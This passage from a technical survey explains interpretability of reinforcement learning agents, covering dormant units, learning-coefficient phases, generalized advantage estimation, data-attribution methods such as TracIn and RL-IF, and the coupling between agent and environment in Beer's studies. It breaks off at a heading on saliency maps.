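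It isn't clear that dormancy is the right thing to measure. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of simulated drones trained with a multi-agent form of PPO, the units with little activation and the units that received almost no gradient were different sets in three of the four hidden layers, and some "dormant" units were still learning. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), also on multi-agent learning, found that several repair methods worked better when they targeted a different set of units, called stagnant units. Dormancy is also hard to interpret. A dormant unit may be dead, or it may respond to something that the current policy no longer encounters, and rollouts from that policy can't distinguish the two.

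In *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test on CIFAR-10. They repeatedly shuffled the labels during training, so the network had to keep learning new answers for the same pictures. With ordinary training, the network recovered poorly after each shuffle, its activations concentrated in fewer directions, and more units went dormant.

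Their remedy is a penalty that pushes the activations towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. They justify it with a simplified model in which only the last layer's weights have to follow a moving target. Along a direction in which the activations have variance v, the distance e between the weights and their current optimum changes as

de/dt = −2ve − (1/v) db/dt

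where b measures how the activations and the targets vary together. The first term shrinks the error, and the second is the push from the moving target. If v is ten times smaller, the error shrinks ten times more slowly and the push is ten times stronger. For a given total variance, an equal spread avoids such weak directions. The model assumes that the spread of the activations stays constant, which the penalty can only approximate.

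The table summarizes whole training runs with Adam, a common optimizer, and with a Kronecker-factored optimizer that also estimates the curvature of the loss. Feature rank is roughly the number of directions the activations use.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Feature rank | Dormant units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 33.0% | 149 | 18.5% |
| Adam with penalty | 50.0% | 263 | 0.4% |
| Kronecker-factored | 62.6% | 167 | 7.9% |
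| Kronecker-factored with penalty | 72.7% | 252 | 0.9% |

The penalty helped with both optimizers. But the Kronecker-factored optimizer without the penalty learned better than Adam with it, even though its network had a much lower rank and about twenty times as many dormant units. Rank and dormancy are therefore poor measures of how well a network can learn, even if they often correlate with it. In reinforcement learning agents, the penalty improved results in 51 of 57 Atari games for a value-based algorithm and in about 68 percent of games for PPO. In Freeway, however, it made the agent play worse even though it raised the rank and reduced dormancy.

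Plasticity loss and legacy features are probably separate problems. The shuffled-label networks struggled to fit their training data, while the networks of Igl and colleagues fitted theirs almost perfectly and failed on new pictures. Igl and colleagues also argued that dead units couldn't be the main cause of their result, because networks with nearly useless early features ended up generalizing well.

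### Reorganization behind a fixed policy

A network may keep changing internally even after it has learned its task. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40 percent of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agents learned through REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, without a value function.

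The typical agent went through three phases, with rapid transitions between them:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability and ignored what it saw.
2. It headed for the top left corner and passed through the cheese on the way if it could.
3. It took a shortest path to the cheese, wherever that was.

The researchers tracked regret and the local learning coefficient. Regret, G, is the gap between the best possible average return and the agent's own. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely training has to set the weights to achieve the current regret. It is defined using the region of weight settings near the trained ones whose regret is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ.

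Suppose a model has two weights. If regret is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If regret is just w₁², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. In these examples, each weight that affects regret adds ½ to λ. A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights work about as well, and in this sense the solution is simple. In practice, the researchers estimate λ by moving the weights randomly near their trained values and recording how much the regret rises.

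The theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner that, after n rollouts, favors the policy with the lowest nG + λ log n, where G is the policy's regret and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. When n is small, the learner can favor a simple but poor policy. As n grows, regret counts for more, and the learner switches to a more complex and better policy. Nobody has established how closely this describes ordinary training, but the experiment fitted the prediction. Over 25 runs, the average coefficient was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

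During the third phase, the coefficient gradually fell again in every run, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Training apparently simplified the computation that produced this behavior. Two checkpoints with nearly identical policies can therefore differ internally, and an explanation of one may not fit the other.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues investigated these hidden changes in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), using a method that Baker, Wang and colleagues developed on small language models in *Structural Inference* (2026). A susceptibility estimates how a quantity tied to one part of a network would respond to a small shift in the training data, such as a shift towards legal text. The team made one starting position slightly more common and estimated how this would change the complexity of each of six parts of the network.

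The method revealed structure that was not visible in the policy. A few starting positions already stood out during the first phase, when the agent ignored its observations. In one group of them, the mouse was on the top row and the cheese was just below the corner. When the researchers removed these positions and their mirror images from training, the share of runs that reached the third phase fell from 91 to 67 percent. Removing a similar set near the opposite corner reduced it only to 89 percent.

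At the start of the third phase, the susceptibilities formed two clusters. One contained the positions that the corner-seeking policy had already handled well and the other the rest, although the agent now did well from both groups. The network seemed to have kept a simple routine from the second phase and added a more complex one for the new cases.

In a later test in the same paper, with different settings, 79 agents passed through the corner-seeking phase and 25 skipped it. The susceptibilities of the two groups still differed at the end of training, but the agents that skipped the phase had usually spent longer in the third phase, so their networks had had more time to simplify. When the researchers compared all the agents 6,000 training steps after each had entered the third phase, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The final networks reflected when the agents had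 reached their final policy, but Elliott and colleagues conclude that they can't detect a separate remnant of the corner-seeking phase.

They did find a lasting effect in agents trained with the cheese placed uniformly at random. Early in the third phase, 80 of 101 such networks handled cheese in one or two directions, such as directly to the left of the mouse, more simply than in the others. The training data favored no direction, and the random initial weights largely determined which ones stood out. By the end of training, special directions were visible in the susceptibilities of only 2 of 97 networks. The researchers then tried to steer the agents by adding activations from a mirrored scene, with the cheese on the opposite side of the mouse. Changing the agents' behavior still took stronger steering in the directions that had stood out early. The early asymmetry had therefore survived,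 though there was little sign of it in the final policy, the final data or the susceptibilities.

### Features without a visible cause

These results suggest that a finished agent may contain features that its final data don't explain. Suppose the agent in the four-by-four room explores the lower half early in training and forms a feature for squares just below a pit. Later it settles on the top row, where the feature responds weakly to a few squares and is useful enough that training preserves it. In rollouts from the final policy, the feature would seem to respond to a few arbitrary top-row squares. A researcher might dismiss it as noise or give it a label that fits only those squares.

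This is an inference, because most of the studies measured how well networks generalize or continue to learn, and none had people identify what features meant before and after the data changed. The susceptibility work looked inside agents, but it compared whole layers in a tiny environment and found no clear remnant of an earlier policy. It also found evidence of simplification, which suggests that further training may remove some remnants once the policy has settled.

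The difficulty does not depend on rewards either. The clearest demonstration of it used a classifier trained on correct labels, so it should also affect a network trained as in DAgger, on a dataset that grows with the learner's experience. An agent is more exposed to it than a classifier because an agent's data change without anyone arranging it.

Researchers could use distillation to test whether a feature is left over from earlier training. They would collect rollouts from the finished agent, train several fresh networks to copy its outputs on them, and look for the same features in each. A feature that appears in the agent but in none of the copies would be a good candidate for a leftover. To find out what it originally responded to, they would need rollouts from earlier in training, which PPO normally discards after each update.

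## Which past experience made the agent act as it does?

When a classifier makes a strange mistake, researchers can search its training data for the examples responsible, such as a batch of mislabelled pictures. A similar search of an agent's rollouts could explain its habits, but it is harder to do. A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the record of a single step may not show whether the action was good. Each round of training also changes the policy that collects the next rollouts, so an early experience can determine which experiences the agent has later.

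### How a late reward reaches an early action

Researchers use the term credit assignment for the problem of tracing a delayed reward to the actions that earned it. PPO agents usually handle it with generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated robots. The method builds on the one-step error from the PPO cycle, the gap between how a step turned out and what the value function had predicted:

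δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A nonzero δ is a kind of surprise. The advantage estimate for an action adds up the surprise at that step and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the first surprise counts, so the estimate is only as accurate as the value function. At 1, the value estimates for later states cancel out, leaving the return the agent actually obtained minus V(sₜ). This estimate doesn't rely on the value function for later states, but it is noisy because the return also reflects luck and every action the agent took afterwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting point.

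With λ at 0.95 and the discount factor γ at 0.999, as in CoinRun, the two kinds of weight fall at very different speeds:

| Steps after the action | Weight of a reward in the return, γˡ | Weight of a surprise in the advantage, (γλ)ˡ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 59.3% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 35.1% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.5% |

A coin 100 steps away keeps about 90 percent of its value in the return, but a surprise 100 steps away adds only about 0.5 percent of its size to the advantage. Schulman and colleagues give a rule of thumb that surprises much more than 1/(1 − γλ) steps away have almost no effect on the advantage. That distance is about 20 steps here, compared with 1,000 for rewards in the return.

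Suppose an agent jumps over a chasm and about 100 steps later reaches the coin, which gives a reward of 1. If the value function is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere, the only prediction error occurs at the coin. The last step before the coin gets an advantage of 1, and the jump gets 0.005. Now suppose the value function has been trained and predicts 0.5 on the near side of the chasm and 0.9 on the far side, because the agent finishes half of its levels from the near side and 90 percent from the far side. The prediction error δ at the jump is then 0.999 × 0.9 − 0.5, or about 0.4, and it counts in full toward the jump's advantage. The error at the coin is small. Almost all the credit for the jump now comes through the learned value function.

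Schulman and colleagues describe this with a response function, which measures how much an action changes the expected reward l steps later. The advantage is the discounted sum of these changes. For the jump, nearly all of the response comes about 100 steps later. If the algorithm replaces rewards with surprises computed from an exact value function, the whole response moves to the moment of the action. A λ below 1 then does no harm, because it cuts off only noise. If the value function is inexact, part of the response still comes late, and the shrinking weights cut off that part along with the noise.

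Schulman and colleagues trained the value function to predict the discounted sum of the rewards that followed each state. With this method, a state 100 steps before the coin has a target of about 0.9 after the first successful run. They also tried targets that use the same shrinking weights as the advantage, and noticed no difference in performance. With those targets and an untrained value function, the first target for that state would be only 0.005, and predictions of the coin's reward would spread to earlier states only over many rounds.

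Their robots show how short the direct reach can be. For a four-legged robot learning to walk, the best settings they compared were γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96. The simulation ran at 100 steps per second, so surprises counted toward an action's credit for only about a fifth of a second after it. Later effects of a badly placed leg could change that credit only through the value function. A two-legged robot learning to stand up did about equally well with λ at 0.96 and at 1, so agents can sometimes learn from full returns instead.

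### One number for each action

In supervised learning, a label such as "a pit touches this square" identifies which property of a picture matters, for training the network and for studying it later. PPO's record of a step contains the state, the action, the reward, the probability the policy gave the action, and estimates of value and advantage, but not the purpose of the action.

An advantage of 0.4 for the jump could mean that the agent crossed a chasm, escaped an enemy, or triggered an error in the value function, which in CoinRun sometimes misidentified part of the background as a coin. The advantage also includes the effects of later events. If an enemy happened to turn away ten steps later, 59 percent of the resulting gain would count towards the jump. Such chance effects average out over many rollouts, but they remain in each record.

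A behavioural clone's training data don't explain why the expert took each step either. But the expert's step is the correct answer by definition, while the advantage in a PPO record is an estimate that may be wrong.

### Attribution when the data stay fixed

Data attribution measures how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which removes an example, trains the model again and compares the results. Since this requires a new training run for every example, researchers usually estimate the result from gradients.

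A widely used estimate is TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020. When training takes a step on example z with learning rate η, it moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. If f is some quantity of interest, such as the model's error on a test picture, the step lowers f by approximately η∇f · ∇ℓ(z). TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used z:

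TracIn(z) = Σ η ∇f · ∇ℓ(z)

If z and the test picture push the weights in the same direction, the score is positive and z helped. If they push in opposite directions, z hurt.

Methods like this assume that removing an example leaves the other examples unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) explains that "what if this experience had been missing?" has two meanings for a learner that collects its own data. Replay removes the experience and trains on the same later data. Recollection removes it and lets the altered learner gather new data. The two give the same answer for an ordinary classifier.

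For the agent in the four-by-four room, deleting a walk and replaying the rest can give a very different result from deleting it and letting the agent collect new walks. Suppose an early lucky walk along the top row made the agent prefer that route. If researchers delete that walk and replay the rest, the agent still trains on hundreds of later walks along the top row, so the deleted one looks unimportant. If they let the agent collect new walks, it may settle on the right-hand side instead, which would suggest that the early walk mattered.

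Rege proves that the two answers can have opposite signs. The proof uses a learner that chooses between two levers twice. After a reward, the learner becomes more likely to pull the same lever again, and the increase is larger if it was unlikely to choose that lever. This correction keeps rarely chosen levers from being underrated. Suppose the learner pulls lever 1 first and gets a reward, which makes it equally likely to pull either lever next. Both levers almost always give a reward, and the second learning step is very large. The question is how the final probability of lever 1 changes if the first reward counts slightly more.

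- Under replay, the second pull stays the same. If it was of lever 1, that choice now looks more expected and earns a smaller boost. If it was of lever 0, that choice looks less expected and earns a larger one. Either way, the final probability of lever 1 falls.
- Under recollection, the learner is more likely to pull lever 1 the second time, and that pull nearly settles its final preference. On average, the final probability of lever 1 rises.

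With a learning rate of 2 for the second pull, Rege's formulas give a fall of about 0.07 under replay and a rise of about 0.89 under recollection for each unit the first reward adds to the odds going into the second pull. That learning rate is unrealistically high, and Rege shows that the gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate when learning rates are small and no action's probability is close to 0 or 1.

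A further theorem shows that replay can't answer the question in general, even if researchers know the result of replaying every possible future. They would still need to know how changing the learner would change the data. The proof relies on environments that react directly to the learner's internal state, but most games react only to its actions. In such games, researchers can in principle compute the recollection answer from logs by giving more weight to futures that the altered policy would have made more likely. The logs must cover every future the altered policy could produce, and each weight is a product of probability ratios over all later actions. Over a full training run of millions of actions, the weights would vary too much to be useful.

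A behavioral clone, a network trained to imitate recorded actions, doesn't have this problem. Its data stay fixed during training, so retraining it without a recorded step and tracing that step's effect through the original run give the same answer. Researchers can therefore use ordinary tools to trace its habits to particular steps. This suggests that the difficulty comes from how agents are trained rather than from the fact that they act. A network trained with DAgger would have the same problem, because its own actions affect which data it trains on next.

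### One round at a time

In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much individual experiences influence agents that store and reuse old experience. They considered leave-one-out retraining, which means retraining the agent without each experience in turn, too computationally demanding in most cases, so they developed an estimate that needs less computation. Deleting the influence of harmful experiences significantly improved agents that had been performing badly.

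PPO discards its experience after each round. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a circular dependence in this kind of training, where experience changes the policy, which then produces new experience. They warn that if researchers ignore how experience affects later data, errors in influence scores "may compound exponentially over rounds". That effect is hard to estimate because the agent draws its actions at random, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through a random draw.

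They avoid the problem by staying within a single round. While PPO updates the policy, the rollouts in its buffer stay fixed, as in supervised learning. The team therefore applied TracIn to each round separately and measured how much each recorded step contributed to that round's update. They did this for two target functions:

f_action = log π(a | s)

f_return = average of log π(a | s) · Â(s, a) over recorded steps

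The first target is the log-probability that the policy π takes action a in state s, so it can be used to find which records made that action more likely. The second is a proxy for the agent's expected return, and it rises with the same shifts in probability that PPO's updates are designed to produce. The real return would be a poor target because it is noisy and because a changed policy encounters different situations, which means there is no fixed test set. In place of a test set, Hu and colleagues used the buffer that the policy had collected at the start of the round.

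#### Harmful records

The team looked at the records that most reduced f_return in several environments. One environment was FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid with holes to avoid and a reward only at the goal, much like the room with two pits. Many of its most harmful records had misleading advantage estimates, which were positive for steps away from the goal and negative for steps towards it. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only part of a larger room, the harmful records included moves away from the goal that had positive advantages.

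To check this in FrozenLake, the researchers estimated the true advantages by averaging returns over many rollouts. A large share of the harmful records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, and the errors were large. These records are bad training data, as mislabelled pictures are for a supervised model, but the agent's own value function, which was still being trained, helped produce the errors.

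If records are harmful because their signs are wrong, discarding those records should work as well as discarding the ones with bad influence scores. It did in FrozenLake, but in MiniGrid it made training worse than ordinary PPO. The team suggests that either its estimates of the true advantages were too noisy in MiniGrid, because the agent rarely visited the same state twice, or gradients also detect other kinds of harm. The explanation therefore has good support in FrozenLake, which is a tiny grid, and much less elsewhere.

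f_return is also somewhat circular, because it uses the same advantage estimates that it is supposed to expose as wrong. Hu and colleagues reply that individual errors matter little as long as the buffer as a whole points towards improvement. Their results fit this. Removing harmful records usually improved the next policy, but it lowered the agent's return in one round of a driving game in which PPO itself got worse. The scores may therefore be least reliable when training goes wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

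When the team filtered out harmful records in every round, agents needed 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. Removing a similar number of random records made training worse, so the scores are informative. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applied the same general idea to language models and reports better results than standard PPO on reasoning tasks.

#### How a habit forms

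Hu and colleagues used f_action to trace how a driving agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage, or did something else and got a negative one. The situation hardly mattered, so a record from an empty stretch of road could strengthen the agent's tendency to slow down behind a car.

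Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, where the agent was close behind another vehicle. Near the end of training, most scores fell close to zero and were mostly noise. The same sequence appeared in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

They quantified the change with a measure of roughness:

roughness = Σ wᵢⱼ(Iᵢ − Iⱼ)² / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here Iᵢ is the rescaled influence of record i, and wᵢⱼ increases with the similarity between records i and j. Roughness is low when similar records have similar influence. It started high, dropped sharply when the agent began to generalize across similar situations, and then stayed low.

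This result is harder to interpret because the researchers measured similarity using the activations of a fully trained network. Two records that produce similar activations in a network tend to produce similar gradients, and so similar influence scores. Roughness would therefore fall as the network approached its final form, whether or not a person would group the situations together. The driving examples suggest that the groups make sense to people, but the curve alone doesn't show this.

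The early pattern complicates explaining a habit by its origins, because the experiences that first strengthened the habit may have nothing to do with the situation in which the finished agent shows it. Each analysis also covers only one round, so it can't show how much of the early influence survived. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so we can't infer from a high score what the agent would have become without the record.

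### Following a record into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, a team that includes several of the same researchers, set out to supply that meaning. They define the influence of a record z by comparing two training runs:

RL-LOO(z) = f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

θ stands for the agent's final weights. θ₋z stands for the final weights after a run in which one update leaves out z and training then continues, with new rollouts from the altered policy. This is the recollection question, asked about a single use of a single record. The target f is the negative of the return target, computed with the final policy and its own rollouts. A negative score therefore means that the agent would have done better without z.

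Measuring this directly would take a new training run for each record. Liu and colleagues' estimator, RL-IF, instead follows the small change in the weights, Δ, that leaving out z would cause. Right after the altered update, the change is

Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(z)

where η is the learning rate and b is the number of records in the update. Ordinary training would have subtracted this amount, so leaving out z adds it back. In each later round, if Δ₀ is the change at the start of the round and Δⱼ the change after j updates, then

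Δⱼ = AⱼΔⱼ₋₁ + BⱼΔ₀

The **optimization term**, Aⱼ, equals I − (η/b)H. The identity matrix I leaves the change Δ as it was. H contains the second derivatives of the loss, summed over the records in the update, and accounts for the same records producing different gradients once the weights have moved. Where the loss curves upwards, as in a valley, the update pulls the weights back towards their original path and Δ shrinks. This term would also appear for a classifier.

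The sampling term Bⱼ equals −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ, where the sum runs over the records x in the update and P(x) is the probability that the policy collects x. Multiplying ∇log P(x)ᵀ by Δ₀ gives the proportional change in that probability. Multiplying the result by ∇ℓ(x) gives the effect on the weights of collecting x more or less often. Bⱼ acts on Δ₀ because the policy at the start of the round collects all the data for that round. In the round that contains z, the term is zero because the rollouts already exist.

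The sampling term avoids the problem of differentiating through random draws, because it uses the gradient of a rollout's probability rather than the gradient of the rollout itself. At the end of training, the score is ∇f · Δ, which is the effect of the remaining change on the target.

A network with a single weight shows how the terms interact when A is 0.9, B is 0.01 and each round has ten updates. The share of a change that survives each round is 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) without the sampling term and 41 percent with it. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.2 after one round and 5.5 after ten, although both are very small by then. Hu and colleagues warned about this kind of compounding.

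#### Harmful at first, helpful later

A sample's measured influence on an agent can change over several rounds of training. In LunarLander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues removed samples and measured the effect on the agent after different numbers of rounds. A sample that helped to steady the lander could look harmful at first and prove beneficial later, while other samples went from beneficial to harmful.

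Some of the errors were systematic. Estimates based on one round tended to overstate the long-term value of samples from late in an episode. This may be because, in generalized advantage estimation, a step just before the landing gets its credit directly from the reward, while an early step depends on a value function that may need several more rounds to recognize a good approach. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

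### Does the effect on later data matter?

The warning about compounding errors suggests that the sampling term should be important. Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 training samples, removed each subset, and retrained the agent 32 times with newly collected rollouts. They calculated the rank correlation between the measured effects and the summed influence scores of each subset. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order.

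| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimization term only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both terms | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Tracking how a change carried through later updates clearly helped, but adding the sampling term, which accounts for the change's effect on later data, made almost no difference.

This result is surprising, but it doesn't refute the warning, because the test covered only two consecutive rounds. Removing a sample in the first round could affect the rollouts in the second, but the test was too short for errors to compound over further rounds. In another test, the team followed influence over as many as five rounds, and RL-IF stayed close to the results of actual retraining while TracIn failed at longer horizons. But they kept the rollouts fixed in that test, which removes the sampling effect.

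Rank correlation also doesn't measure some of the effects the sampling term might have. In the one-weight example, the term multiplies the influence of every record from the same update by the same factor, so the scores could be wrong by a factor of five and the ranking would still be perfect. With correlations near 0.2, both versions of RL-IF leave most of the ordering unexplained. Some of that is noise from retraining, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

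In FrozenLake, the sampling term did seem to matter. Liu and colleagues removed individual samples, again over two rounds, and let later rollouts change. The estimated effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.69 with both terms, 0.46 with the optimization term alone, and 0.54 with TracIn. The standard errors are large, about 0.16 for the two lower figures, so this is suggestive at best.

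The team's measurements suggest a reason for the difference. The learning rate was 50 times higher in FrozenLake than in the robot tasks, and the loss was much less curved, so training did less to pull the weights back. A rough index of the sampling effect, which combines these quantities with the policy's sensitivity to its weights, was about 500 times larger in FrozenLake than in HalfCheetah and about 18,000 times larger than in Ant. This agrees with Rege's result that replay is a good approximation when learning rates are small.

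The theory in *RL-IF* also looks more reassuring than it is. If the sampling term can change the result by at most a fraction ρₜ in round t, then after H rounds the relative gap between the two versions is at most

(1 + ρ₁)(1 + ρ₂) … (1 + ρ_H) − 1

Liu and colleagues assume that the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of rounds since the removed sample. Then ρ falls too, and if it starts small, the bound grows only logarithmically. If ρ starts at 1 percent, the bound reaches about 7 percent after 500 rounds, the length of the team's Ant runs. But if the learning rate stays constant, so does the limit on ρ, and the same formula gives 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or roughly 144. The gap could then be over a hundred times larger than the optimization effect, though this is only an upper limit and the real gap may be far smaller. The exponential warning and the logarithmic bound are consistent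 because they follow from different assumptions about the learning rate. For its own experiments, the team lists a single learning rate per environment.

The method's practical success doesn't answer the question either. RINSE, a filter based on the optimization term alone, scores the records from up to five rounds, removes the most harmful ones and trains again from the start of that window. On average, it needed 43 percent fewer rollouts than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. But the second pass reuses the stored rollouts, so removing a record can't change the later data within the window. The optimization term is the right tool for this kind of replay.

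Even the version of RL-IF with both terms leaves out part of the sampling effect. The probability of collecting a record depends on the chance of reaching the state and the chance of choosing the action there, but Liu and colleagues used only the action's probability to keep the computation manageable. In the four-by-four room, their estimate would account for a changed policy stepping right more often from the starting square, but not for the extra time the agent then spends in the lower half of the room, where it has different things to learn.

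## Why can't the network be understood apart from its environment?

An agent's weights stop changing when training ends, but its actions still determine the inputs its network receives next. The same network can therefore behave differently if it is moved to another environment. It is also possible for very different networks to produce identical behavior in a given environment.

### Two agents on the same path

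Suppose two agents in the four-by-four room both go up the left-hand side and along the top row. The first checks whether there is a wall above it, then steps right if there is and up if there isn't. The second ignores its observations and follows a stored list of moves, which is up, up, up, right, right, right. Their rollouts are identical, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them in this room.

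Now suppose the floor is slippery and one upward step fails. The first agent tries again and reaches the exit in seven steps. The second turns right one row too early and walks into a pit.

The first agent climbs three squares because of the height of the room, and nothing in its rule corresponds to the number three. In a room ten squares high, the same rule would take it up nine squares. Only the second agent needs a step counter, so a researcher who searched for one in the first agent's network would be looking for the wrong thing.

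Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this kind of hidden difference with trained agents in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. Each agent walked down a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor, then turned left or right to reach a pill. Agent A trained only on mazes where each type of floor always appeared with the pill on the same side, so it could find the pill by looking at the floor. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor type and pill side.

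| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill on the left, with the usual floor: agent turns left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Pill on the left, whatever the floor: agent turns left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Floor chosen without regard to the pill: agent turns to the side that went with that floor | about 99% | about 50% |

Agent A was following the floor. When the researchers broke the link between the floor and the pill, the floor was a wrong cue about half of the time, and the agent went the wrong way about as often.

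### One system with four parts

Déletang and colleagues write the agent and its environment as a single system. At each step t, the world has a state w, and the agent receives an observation o, updates its memory m and takes an action a:

wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

oₜ = O(wₜ)

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ = A(mₜ)

The environment supplies W and O, and the trained network supplies M and A. Most interpretability tools examine only M and A, but all four functions together produce the behavior.

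The idea is older than modern deep learning. Randall Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems, which means that each affects how the other changes over time. A toy example shows why this matters. Let x be an agent's distance to the right of some object, and let m be the activation of its only memory unit:

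dx/dt = −m

dm/dt = x

The first equation describes how the agent's position x changes, and the second describes how its memory unit m accumulates what it senses. If x stays fixed, m rises or falls steadily, and if m stays fixed, the agent drifts in one direction. But when the two equations run together, the agent swings back and forth across the object forever. Neither equation produces this oscillation by itself, so a search for an oscillator inside the network would fail.

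### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

In 2003, Beer published a full analysis of a simulated agent with this kind of coupling. The agent can only move sideways, and it has to catch a falling object if it is a circle and avoid it if it is a diamond. Its network has 14 neurons, including seven sensory and two motor neurons, and an evolutionary algorithm set its parameters. The evolved agent unexpectedly moved from side to side under the object several times before settling beneath it or moving away.

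Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, explains how Beer accounted for this scanning. Sixteen equations describe the whole system: 14 for the neurons, one for the agent's horizontal position and one for the object's height. Beer split them into the network and the environment and proceeded in two steps:

1. For every relative position of agent and object, Beer worked out the speed at which the agent would settle if its sensory input stayed frozen there. This gave a map with some regions that direct the agent towards the object and others that direct it away.
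2. Beer then drew the agent's actual paths on the map. The neurons take time to respond, so an agent that crosses a region quickly overshoots it, while one that stays longer turns round.

The scanning is a series of such overshoots and turns. Explaining it requires both the map, which describes how each position affects the network, and the paths, which describe how the network's output changes the position. This explanation also supports predictions. Shrinking the map's central region made the agent avoid objects more often, and enlarging it made the agent catch them more often.

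Beer also looked inside the network. The contributions of four interneurons (the neurons between sensors and motors) added up to roughly the whole map for circles, and a fifth seemed unimportant. This explains why the network responds as it does at each position, but it doesn't by itself explain the scanning.

Beer concluded that the agent's distinction between circles and diamonds arises only as its network, body and environment interact. Johnson, Philippides and Husbands later found some support for this conclusion when they replaced the network in Beer's task with a model of a springy body. The agent still behaved adaptively, and its body did most of the computation.

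The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, doubts that the conclusion extends to more complex agents. A child playing the same game might make a wrong move and recognize the mistake while making it. Explaining this would probably require internal states that represent "circle" and "diamond" separately from the movement. The CoinRun agent's buzzsaw feature supports Clark's caution. The coupled view allows for readable features in a network, but implies that a list of them may not explain the behavior.

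Beer's method is also hard to scale. It worked because two numbers, the object's relative horizontal position and its height, determine what the agent senses, so the map can be drawn on a page. A single CoinRun frame, by contrast, contains 12,288 numbers. Zednik leaves open how far the method will extend to larger and more realistic systems.

Even a modest increase in a task's complexity can make an agent's network harder to analyse. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer studied agents that had to catch two falling objects. The researchers had to analyse the task before they could analyse any network, so they sorted 100,000 random trials into 24 categories. Their best agent caught both objects in 99 percent of all trials, but in only 20 percent of those where one object overtook the other while the agent couldn't see both. The overall score hid this weakness because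 only about one trial in a thousand was of this kind. Another agent caught both objects in only 92 percent of all trials, but in 89 percent of these rare ones. Without analysing the task, the researchers wouldn't have known what difference between the two networks to look for.

### Heat maps of Atari games

Most researchers who study game-playing agents use simpler tools, such as saliency maps, which are heat maps showing how much each part of an image influenced the network's output. With a photograph, researchers use the map to explain one output, but with agents they often watch a series of maps and infer a strategy.

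In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of the three, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside it, and the agent went past without eating it. Other claims were too vague to test, such as one that a submarine agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

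To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues rewrote them in a fixed form: if certain objects are salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, and this results in a certain behavior. They then tested three claims on agents trained with A2C, a relative of PPO, using three kinds of map:

- Jacobian maps use the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.
- Perturbation maps blur one small region at a time and record how the output changes.
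- Object maps hide one object at a time and record how the output changes.

All three methods work on pixels, and blurring or hiding them can produce images that the game never would. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's state and let the game draw the new image. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that exposes every object's position. If an object is bright in the saliency map because the agent has learned a concept such as "tunnel", it should stay bright when the researchers move it.

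#### Tunnels, scores and enemies

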